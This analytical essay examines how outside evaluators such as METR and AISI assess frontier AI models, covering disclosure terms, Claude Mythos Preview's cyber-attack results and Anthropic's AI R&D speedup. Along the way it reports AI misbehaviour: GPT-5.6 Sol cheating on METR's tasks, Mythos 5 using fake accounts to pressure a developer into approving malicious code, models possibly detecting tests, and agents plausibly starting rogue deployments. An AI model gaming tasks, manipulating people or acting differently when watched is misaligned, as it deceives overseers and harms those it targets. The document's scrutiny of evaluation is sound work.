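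The decision not to invite comparisons between companies is harder to judge. It probably reduced pressure on rivals to hurry, since nobody could tell from the report who was ahead. But it also made it harder for customers and regulators to see whose monitoring was weakest, and embarrassment might have led that company to improve. METR could have compared the companies' safeguards without comparing their models' abilities.

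### Was the access worth the concessions?

METR had no legal power to inspect the companies, so without the concessions there might have been no *Frontier Risk Report*. The public had little other independent evidence about models that companies used only internally. METR normally waits for a model's release before publishing an estimate, but this report covered a fixed period, whether or not a company released anything.

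The concessions also did less damage because the result was worrying. Silent exits, redactions and dropped criticisms would all tend to make the companies look safer. METR still found that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment, and readers have little reason to think the omissions exaggerated that danger. A reassuring report written under the same terms would deserve much less trust. METR's other finding, that rogue deployments would not have been very hard to shut down, is reassuring and so needs more caution.

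METR published about two months after the assessment period ended, long enough for time horizons to grow by roughly 40% at AISI's estimated rate of progress. Some of this delay came from METR's work analysing evidence from four companies and writing five reports, rather than from waiting for the companies to approve their information.

A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true of a voluntary project, and it explains why METR offered so much. The pilot was still worth doing on these terms. Letting companies withdraw silently would be harder to defend in later rounds, once they know what the process involves and can decide beforehand whether to accept it. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

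The improved terms did not carry over to every METR evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under another non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI again had the right to approve the text. The model cheated more often on METR's tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating:

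| How METR treated cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest, so the test couldn't show whether the model had made a jump. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

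That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but it shows how much the approval clause could matter. The public tasks were inconclusive, so METR needed OpenAI's information to decide whether there had been a jump. If that information had supported the opposite conclusion, OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing a risk conclusion based on it. METR again reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

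### Proposals for deeper access

Deeper access makes evaluations more accurate, but under terms like OpenAI's, an evaluator that relies more on non-public information can publish fewer conclusions without the developer's permission. Two proposals from January 2026 would give outsiders much more access, but they differ in how much they protect the evaluator's freedom to publish.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, based on their reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

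| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, visible reasoning, a version without trained refusals | The system prompt, topics excluded from training data, a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | All of the above, plus fine-tuning and the probability of each output token | A detailed description of the developer's own tests | A significant capability jump |
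| 3 | All of the above, plus the model's internal activations | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | A large jump when the decision to release depends on the result |

The first two levels would last at least 20 business days, and the third longer. METR sent OpenAI its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only ten days after first receiving the model. Charnock and colleagues think leading developers could already offer the second level.

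Charnock and colleagues treat confidentiality mainly as a way to make access safer. Developers could use non-disclosure agreements, give evaluators temporary accounts, record which files they open, and redact sensitive information that isn't central to the results. These measures address a real problem, since an evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's secrets to another. But Charnock and colleagues give little attention to who may publish the findings, so a developer could offer the deepest level of access and still keep a veto over the report.

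Brundage and colleagues pay more attention to independence. They propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts would use non-public information to check a developer's claims about safety and security. The audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

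Under this proposal, a company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. Its board and executives would receive the full report, and regulators sometimes would too. Everyone else might get a summary or a redacted version, much as investors rely on an auditor's opinion without reading every invoice. Restricting the full report makes sense for protecting trade secrets and working attacks. It is less satisfactory for a capability jump, because hospitals and network operators need to know about the jump itself and might have to wait for a summary that the company has little reason to hurry.

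Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance, so that readers would know how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which nobody can yet reach, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Stating the level would have helped readers of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, who had to find a note to learn that METR hadn't verified OpenAI's assurances.

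Companies would need a reason to accept such audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when buying AI systems and quickly decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from coverage. Either step could reduce the imbalance METR faced, because a company that refused an audit might lose customers or find insurance harder to get.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that confidentiality terms should not let a company suppress material findings. Under their proposal, every evaluation would produce a public statement of its scope, overall result and limitations, so none could end without a public record. The company and an oversight body would receive the full findings. If the company disputed a conclusion, an independent panel would examine it, and any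 unresolved disagreement would stay in the record.

Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a bad result by withholding the information needed to reach it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, an evaluator without OpenAI's other benchmark scores could have reported that it couldn't rule out a jump, and said what it had requested but not received.

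This system would need a lot of new administration, including a body to approve evaluators and another to settle disputes, and both would have to act within days to be useful before a release. All four of the paper's authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of them also work for the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, so they all have an interest in a larger role for independent evaluators. Their rule against suppressing findings doesn't depend on the rest of the system, so an evaluator could ask for it in its next contract.

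### Common terms for evaluators

Some evaluators have started to set their conditions together. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations and lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND for its public launch. The forum's 2025 standard, *AEF-1*, sets out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Its authors include staff from Epoch AI and METR, which had both already worked under restrictive agreements with OpenAI.

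According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard requires enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. It recommends that developers share system prompts, their own test results, and information about training and known vulnerabilities. If customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to too. An evaluator could cite these conditions to refuse a test so limited that it would probably miss a jump.

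SecureBio follows AEF-1 and some additional practices, and its published redaction rules are stricter than METR's agreements with OpenAI. Developers may not redact SecureBio's results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information and protected intellectual property, and it states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

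The exception for intellectual property could still cause arguments. A developer might say that a test score reveals something about its training method, when its real worry is the publicity. SecureBio's rule depends partly on why the developer wants a passage removed, and motives are hard to prove. A safer contract would list the protected subjects in advance and state that a model's scores and risk level are not among them. The two sides could send any other dispute to a neutral expert, with a deadline of a few days.

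A developer that dislikes such terms can look for a more accommodating evaluator. It would have fewer options if all the forum's members refused contracts that let a developer block unfavourable findings.

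## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump published within a week

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company would let only selected organisations use it. Six days later, AISI published its own test results. Evaluators seldom publish so soon about a model that the public can't use.

Anthropic wanted people to know about the jump. In the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, it gave a "large increase in capabilities" as its reason for not releasing the model generally. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter, Anthropic also disclosed that the model had completed an outside tester's simulated attack on a company network, which no other leading model had done. AISI therefore only had to decide how much to add, not whether to reveal the jump.

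Anthropic had known about the model for much longer than a week. According to *Section 1* of the same summary, staff could first use a version of it on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

### What AISI found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert tasks.

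AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

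Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure reveals little about whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment.

AISI's staff had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, the usual defensive software was missing, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had let it in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. This limitation is serious because a real security team might notice the alarms at step 5 and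 remove the attacker.

### Was it a jump?

The result that got the most attention, the first full completion of The Last Ones, is weak evidence on its own that Mythos Preview is more capable than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0 of 10. If the two models were equally good, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the 20 attempts. All three belong to Mythos Preview in 120 of the 1,140 possible combinations, so the chance of a result this favourable to it is about 11%. This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a figure below 5%.

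Opus 4.6 may have failed by chance. A model with a 15% chance of completing the attack on each attempt would still have about a 20% chance of failing ten times in a row.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also made ten attempts without completing the attack. Adding its attempts to those of Opus 4.6 makes the comparison 3 of 10 against 0 of 20 and lowers the chance to about 3%. But this treats two different models as one, and choosing a comparison after seeing the results can make them look more impressive.

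The step counts are more informative because they distinguish an attempt that nearly succeeded from one that failed at the start. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose by about eight steps in the 18 months between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. With 100 million, Mythos Preview added six steps in about two months, which is a large gain even allowing for two caveats. The different budgets exaggerate the contrast, since newer models benefit more from extra tokens. The steps also form a chain, so a model that gets past one hard step may then complete several easy ones.

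The 73% score on expert tasks is weak evidence of a jump. AISI described "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and used "significant improvement" only for the simulated attacks. The two easiest levels had become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos Preview scored about 95% and 85% on them, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

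Comparing the model with the earlier trend gives a stronger answer. Mythos Preview was well above the trend AISI estimated in February, in which cyber horizons doubled every 4.7 months. That estimate didn't depend much on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The Mythos result is probably the best public evidence of a jump, because even the low end of its interval is three months ahead of the trend. The index includes AISI's tests, so the result isn't independent of AISI's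 evidence, and it also includes scores that developers reported for their own models.

The index also mostly measures how well a model exploits known weaknesses. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had spent that much on them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, whose developers had reportedly already checked the code with several AI tools.

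So AISI was right to call the model a step up, at least in carrying out attacks. Its evidence as a whole supports that claim better than the most quotable part does alone.

### A stronger version in May

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and published the results in May. The table compares the two checkpoints, and the third column shows the results of the same exact test as before.

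| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Chance of doing this well if no better than Opus 4.6 | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April results | 3 of 10 | 11% | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, May results | 6 of 10 | 0.5% | 3 of 10 |

With six completions, chance no longer plausibly explains the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The improvement between the two checkpoints is less certain. If they were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. Its three completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

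The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners were using the newer checkpoint. Anthropic released it to them on 7 April, according to Epoch AI. So AISI's April report described a weaker model than the one about 50 organisations already had. A power company that read in April that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would have been wrong to be reassured.

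The mix-up also confused the public debate. Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found this was true of the early version.

AISI was right not to wait for the newer checkpoint, because waiting would have delayed a useful warning by about a month. But a first announcement should identify the version tested and state whether customers have the same one. It should also present failures as less conclusive than successes, because a model that fails may succeed with more training, better prompts or a larger token budget. AISI did warn that scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. It could have added that a later version might also do better, and that it planned to test one if Anthropic provided it.

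### What AISI published and what it left out

AISI published enough for other evaluators to judge the strength of its evidence:

- the model's name and its scores at different levels of difficulty
- the number of runs and the token budget for each model
- a chart of the average steps completed at each budget, with the best and worst attempts
- the failure on Cooling Tower and the reasons that real networks could be harder to attack

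The report contains no prompts, transcripts or attack code, and it doesn't identify the weaknesses the model exploited. It also doesn't explain why the model had improved, which AISI may not have known. Ordinary readers lose very little from these omissions. But AISI could have published the step count for each attempt without harm, and this would have let outsiders properly test the difference between 22 and 16.

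AISI also didn't state whether Anthropic had reviewed the text or asked for cuts. There is no sign that Anthropic did either, but AISI could have included a one-sentence redaction statement.

Naming the model was safer than usual because attackers who learned that Mythos Preview was the best tool still couldn't buy access to it. Rival developers could learn from the results how far ahead Anthropic was, but Anthropic had already announced that.

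AISI recommended that defenders install security updates regularly, control who can access what, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to help organisations protect against common attacks. A security specialist could have given the same advice ten years earlier, but it suited the finding that the model could attack weakly defended networks, and it gave attackers no hints. Its main weakness was that it gave organisations no date to work towards, since AISI expected other developers to build similar models but didn't estimate when.

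Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the model, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic's announcement may well have prompted most of this response, so it is hard to know how much AISI's report contributed.

### Why METR took until May

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, before AISI published anything, but did not release a result until 8 May. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so METR declined to give a more precise figure.

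This result doesn't show a jump. The best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours in February and March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If horizons double every 4.2 months, two months of ordinary progress would raise that to about 17 hours. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's horizons at an 80% success rate, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. The model could have been far above the trend, since 16 hours was a minimum, but METR's tasks were too short to measure a much longer horizon. An evaluator that measured only software ability might have missed the jump that AISI found in cyber attacks.

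METR's rule of waiting until a model is public explains why it published nothing while Mythos Preview was secret. It apparently counted the model as public once Anthropic announced it, even though few people could use it. The rule doesn't explain the 31-day delay after the announcement.

METR has not given a specific reason for those 31 days, but two are likely. First, it has limited capacity and was working on other models, publishing estimates for GPT-5.4 on 10 April and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April. Second, it had to decide how to handle a result near the limit of what its test can measure. It added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same day it published the Mythos Preview estimate.

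Confidentiality may also have been a factor. METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic and three other companies ran from 16 February to 16 March. If the March test was part of that pilot, METR may have needed Anthropic's permission to use the result, but METR hasn't linked the test to the pilot.

The delay probably did little harm, because AISI had already published a clearer warning. It would have mattered more if Anthropic had kept the model for internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* suggests a partial solution for such cases. On 19 May, METR reported that the companies' best internal models likely had horizons of 16 hours or more, but it did not attribute the figure to any one company. Readers learned roughly what the industry could do without any developer having to announce an unreleased model.

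### A head start for some defenders

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's plan for the model, names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to search their own products and open-source software for vulnerabilities, then fix what they found before attackers had a similar model. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public announcement.

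Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in addition to the free usage. This was sensible, because volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software and may not have time to handle a sudden increase in bug reports. The company also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic described these two only after the developers had fixed them.

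For many unfixed bugs, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Readers can't work out the document from the hash, but once they have the document they can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered it. Anthropic could therefore keep the details of a bug from attackers in April and prove later that it had known about the bug then.

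Evaluators could do the same with a full report on a jump. They would publish a summary and a hash of the complete text, including the elicitation method, and release the text when it was safe. Readers could then check that the evaluators had not changed the report in the meantime. Until the release, readers would still have to take the findings on trust, because a hash doesn't show whether a report is true. If the hidden text were short, such as a single score, the evaluators would need to add random characters before hashing it, or someone could find the score by hashing every possible value.

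The partners seem to have found a lot of bugs. According to The Decoder, Logan Graham, who leads related security testing at Anthropic, said some found twice as many serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks as they normally would in a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed a record 423 security issues in April. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they don't separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger effort.

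It is also hard to say how long the head start lasted, because Anthropic still didn't sell the unrestricted ability to everyone when it released a successor in June, about nine weeks after the announcement. According to Anthropic, the general public got one version, Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous cyber and biology tasks, and a small group of trusted partners got another, Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

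Attackers could use other models, however. By May, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones as often as the early Mythos Preview had. The Decoder reported that Palo Alto Networks, a launch partner, first predicted that attackers would have comparable models within six months, then said the date was getting closer. Software companies can do a lot to prepare in two or three months, but a hospital with old equipment may need years.

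### Who was left out

Organisations outside Glasswing still benefited when partners fixed shared software, because a patch from Microsoft or Apple protects any customer who installs it. But a company that relied on its own software, or on a small supplier without access, had to wait or use weaker models. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme.

Access also depended on nationality. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was blocking China and apparently the European Union, while OpenAI had approached the EU about early access to its own cyber model. If that is right, officials in the blocked jurisdictions could read AISI's warning but couldn't test the model themselves.

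Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, object to developers making these choices privately. They argue that no company knows enough about every industry to identify all the important software, so developers will miss some essential services. Favoured companies may also gain an advantage over competitors. For example, JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners. Other banks may have been among the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic didn't name in its announcement, but their customers had no way to tell.

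The essay proposes public rules on who is eligible for access, what they must do in return, in what order they get it and who coordinates the process. Comcast would benefit from such rules, because it runs communications networks and was not a named launch partner. The proposal is still good, because publishing the criteria would not help an attacker and would let an overlooked hospital system or water company make its case.

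Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in April, when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this work. In October, it introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The application process is now clearer, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

### Was it marketing?

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to attract attention. They compared the announcement to OpenAI's 2019 claim that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview widely and was using the danger as a flattering excuse. The Decoder, which reported these accusations in April, called them speculation.

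AISI's results count against the claim that there was nothing new to worry about. AISI doesn't sell the model, and it reported the model's failure on Cooling Tower along with its successes. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of tests. However, neither could show whether Anthropic restricted access because the model was dangerous, because it had too few computers, for marketing, or for some combination of these reasons.

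Sceptics had a better argument about cost. XBOW, a security company, tested Mythos Preview and found it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. But XBOW found that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer often gave equal or better results for less money, according to The Decoder. If an attacker can get the same result from a cheaper public model, restricting the best one delays attackers less than its test scores suggest.

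An evaluator can't stop a developer from using its findings as advertising, but it can make them less useful for that by putting the limitations next to the headline figure, as AISI did. It could also test the best public model with the same total spending, which would show how much of the danger was new.

### The dispute over access in September 2026

Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to AISI first. According to Jones, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported for Semafor that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed leading models.

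Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other American and international partners as quickly as possible. It didn't explain why a British government tester could not be one of the first. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI was still collaborating closely with companies, including Anthropic.

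In June, the US government had already temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The Commerce Department had been concerned that users could get around the safeguards.

A fuller explanation emerged later in September. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Politico reporting relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic declined to comment.

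There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for something it had published. AISI's reports on Mythos Preview had mostly supported the company's claims, and the White House request, which applied to OpenAI as well, is a more likely explanation. But it is incomplete, because American policy did not keep every new model from British testers. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Jones says Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US officials had finished with Astra or were more cautious about a model with fewer safeguards, but neither company has said.

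On 12 October, the British government announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, was "very confident" about testing the latest models but warned that a country relying on another's technology couldn't count on any arrangement lasting (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

AISI also continued to publish results unflattering to Anthropic. Later in October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described an AISI test in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models had detected that they were being tested.

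If AISI had lost access for longer, the public might have noticed only that its reports had stopped. In this case, its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model. Evaluators could make such disclosures routine by listing the major models they asked to test before release but did not receive. The list would not reveal how any model works, and readers would not take the absence of a test as a good result.

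## METR's redacted report on Anthropic, November 2026

METR spent eleven weeks in autumn 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. This is a rare case of a developer openly citing race dynamics as a reason to withhold an evaluator's evidence.

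### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic had committed in September to stronger outside assessment. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, it announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and give the public "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. METR's redacted report in November gave the public its conclusions but much less of the evidence.

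METR had set out its approach to transparency the day before Anthropic's announcement. The terms for the R&D study let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

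Anthropic had kept much more power over another METR review, published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could veto publication or redact any part of the text, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than the team studying the company's research.

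The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, since the stricter agreement led to an unredacted review and the more generous one to a heavily redacted report. The new terms were still an improvement, because Anthropic could no longer block a whole report and readers would at least learn that something important was missing. In METR's pilot earlier in the year, companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information.

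METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try unreleased models itself, so it had to rely on the company's records of how they performed.

### What METR studied

METR staffed the study with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Between 12 August and 29 October, they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They published a week after the study ended, which is quick for a project of this size.

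Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program pass a set of tests. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because single benchmarks saturate, Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty to estimate one ability score for each model.

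In the basic version of this method, a model with ability *C* gets an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. If *a* is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Models 10, 20 and 30 points more able score 73%, 88% and 95%. The last ten points of ability raise the score by only seven percentage points, so the index needs hard benchmarks to measure the best models accurately.

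METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year of progress at the new rate would have taken nearly two years at the earlier one.

### A faster rate is not the same as a jump

Claude Mythos Preview was a capability jump because one model was well above the earlier trend. Later models could still have improved at the old pace, which would have kept Anthropic ahead of that trend by the same amount. A rise in the rate of progress would instead make the gap keep growing.

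The table compares a hypothetical six-month jump with steady progress at 1.9 times the old pace. Each figure is how far ahead of the old trend the company would be.

| Time since the change | One six-month jump, then the old pace | Steady progress at 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months ahead | 2.7 months ahead |
| 6 months | 6 months ahead | 5.4 months ahead |
| 12 months | 6 months ahead | 10.8 months ahead |
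| 24 months | 6 months ahead | 21.6 months ahead |

A single jump in capability and a lasting change in pace are hard to tell apart after six or seven months, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after October 2025. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that there had been one large jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this explanation. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) According to Brinsa, METR thought only that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

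This also makes a change in pace harder for outsiders to detect. An evaluator can detect a jump by testing one new model and comparing it with public ones. To measure Anthropic's pace, METR needed data that only Anthropic could supply, namely scores for models it had never released and the dates when most of its employees could first use them.

The right warning also depends on whether capability jumped once or began rising faster. A hospital that is improving its computer security loses a fixed amount of time after a single jump, but if the rate has risen, it loses more time on the later dates in its plan. If the hospital expected attackers to have a certain ability in 24 months, they would have it in under 13 months at 1.9 times the old pace, or in about 9 to 16 months across METR's interval. This assumes that other developers speed up as much as Anthropic and that the ability follows the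 index, neither of which METR established.

### How reliable is the 1.9?

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. With other assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

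This assumption matters so much because ability has no natural unit. Nobody can say how many points harder one mathematics benchmark is than another without a statistical model, and if that model spreads the hardest tasks further apart, recent progress looks faster. If the figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4 instead of 1.9. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the later rise looks steeper than it was and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Those companies' older models would then look better than they were, and 1.4 would be too low.

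*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of the Mythos jump, gives some reason to doubt the second explanation. It suggested that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's. Nobody outside Anthropic seems able to settle this, but raw scores on individual benchmarks would help.

Anthropic had already acknowledged several weaknesses in the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the company's documentation for Mythos Preview, lists a shortage of sufficiently hard benchmarks, sensitivity to the company's choice of benchmarks, and little overlap between its internal data and public data. The small overlap especially weakens comparisons between companies, because shared tests put their models on the same scale.

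The baseline is also uncertain. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, so an ordinary recovery could look like acceleration. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers began releasing these models in late 2024, so METR's baseline period already included some fast progress. If the further doubling is real, that makes it more impressive.

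The benchmark evidence alone supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, but it doesn't establish by how much. METR's confidence in a speedup of about two times also came from material that Anthropic redacted. The result is slightly more credible because the team apparently wasn't looking for it. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

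### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace doubled, the simplest calculation attributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0 to AI and the other 0.2 to things like hiring. Without AI, Anthropic's pace would then have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

METR was more confident about what hadn't caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. This was an important alternative explanation, because a company can improve its models for a while by buying more computing power, even if its research becomes no more productive. METR thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had credited the Mythos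 jump to human research, without giving the details.

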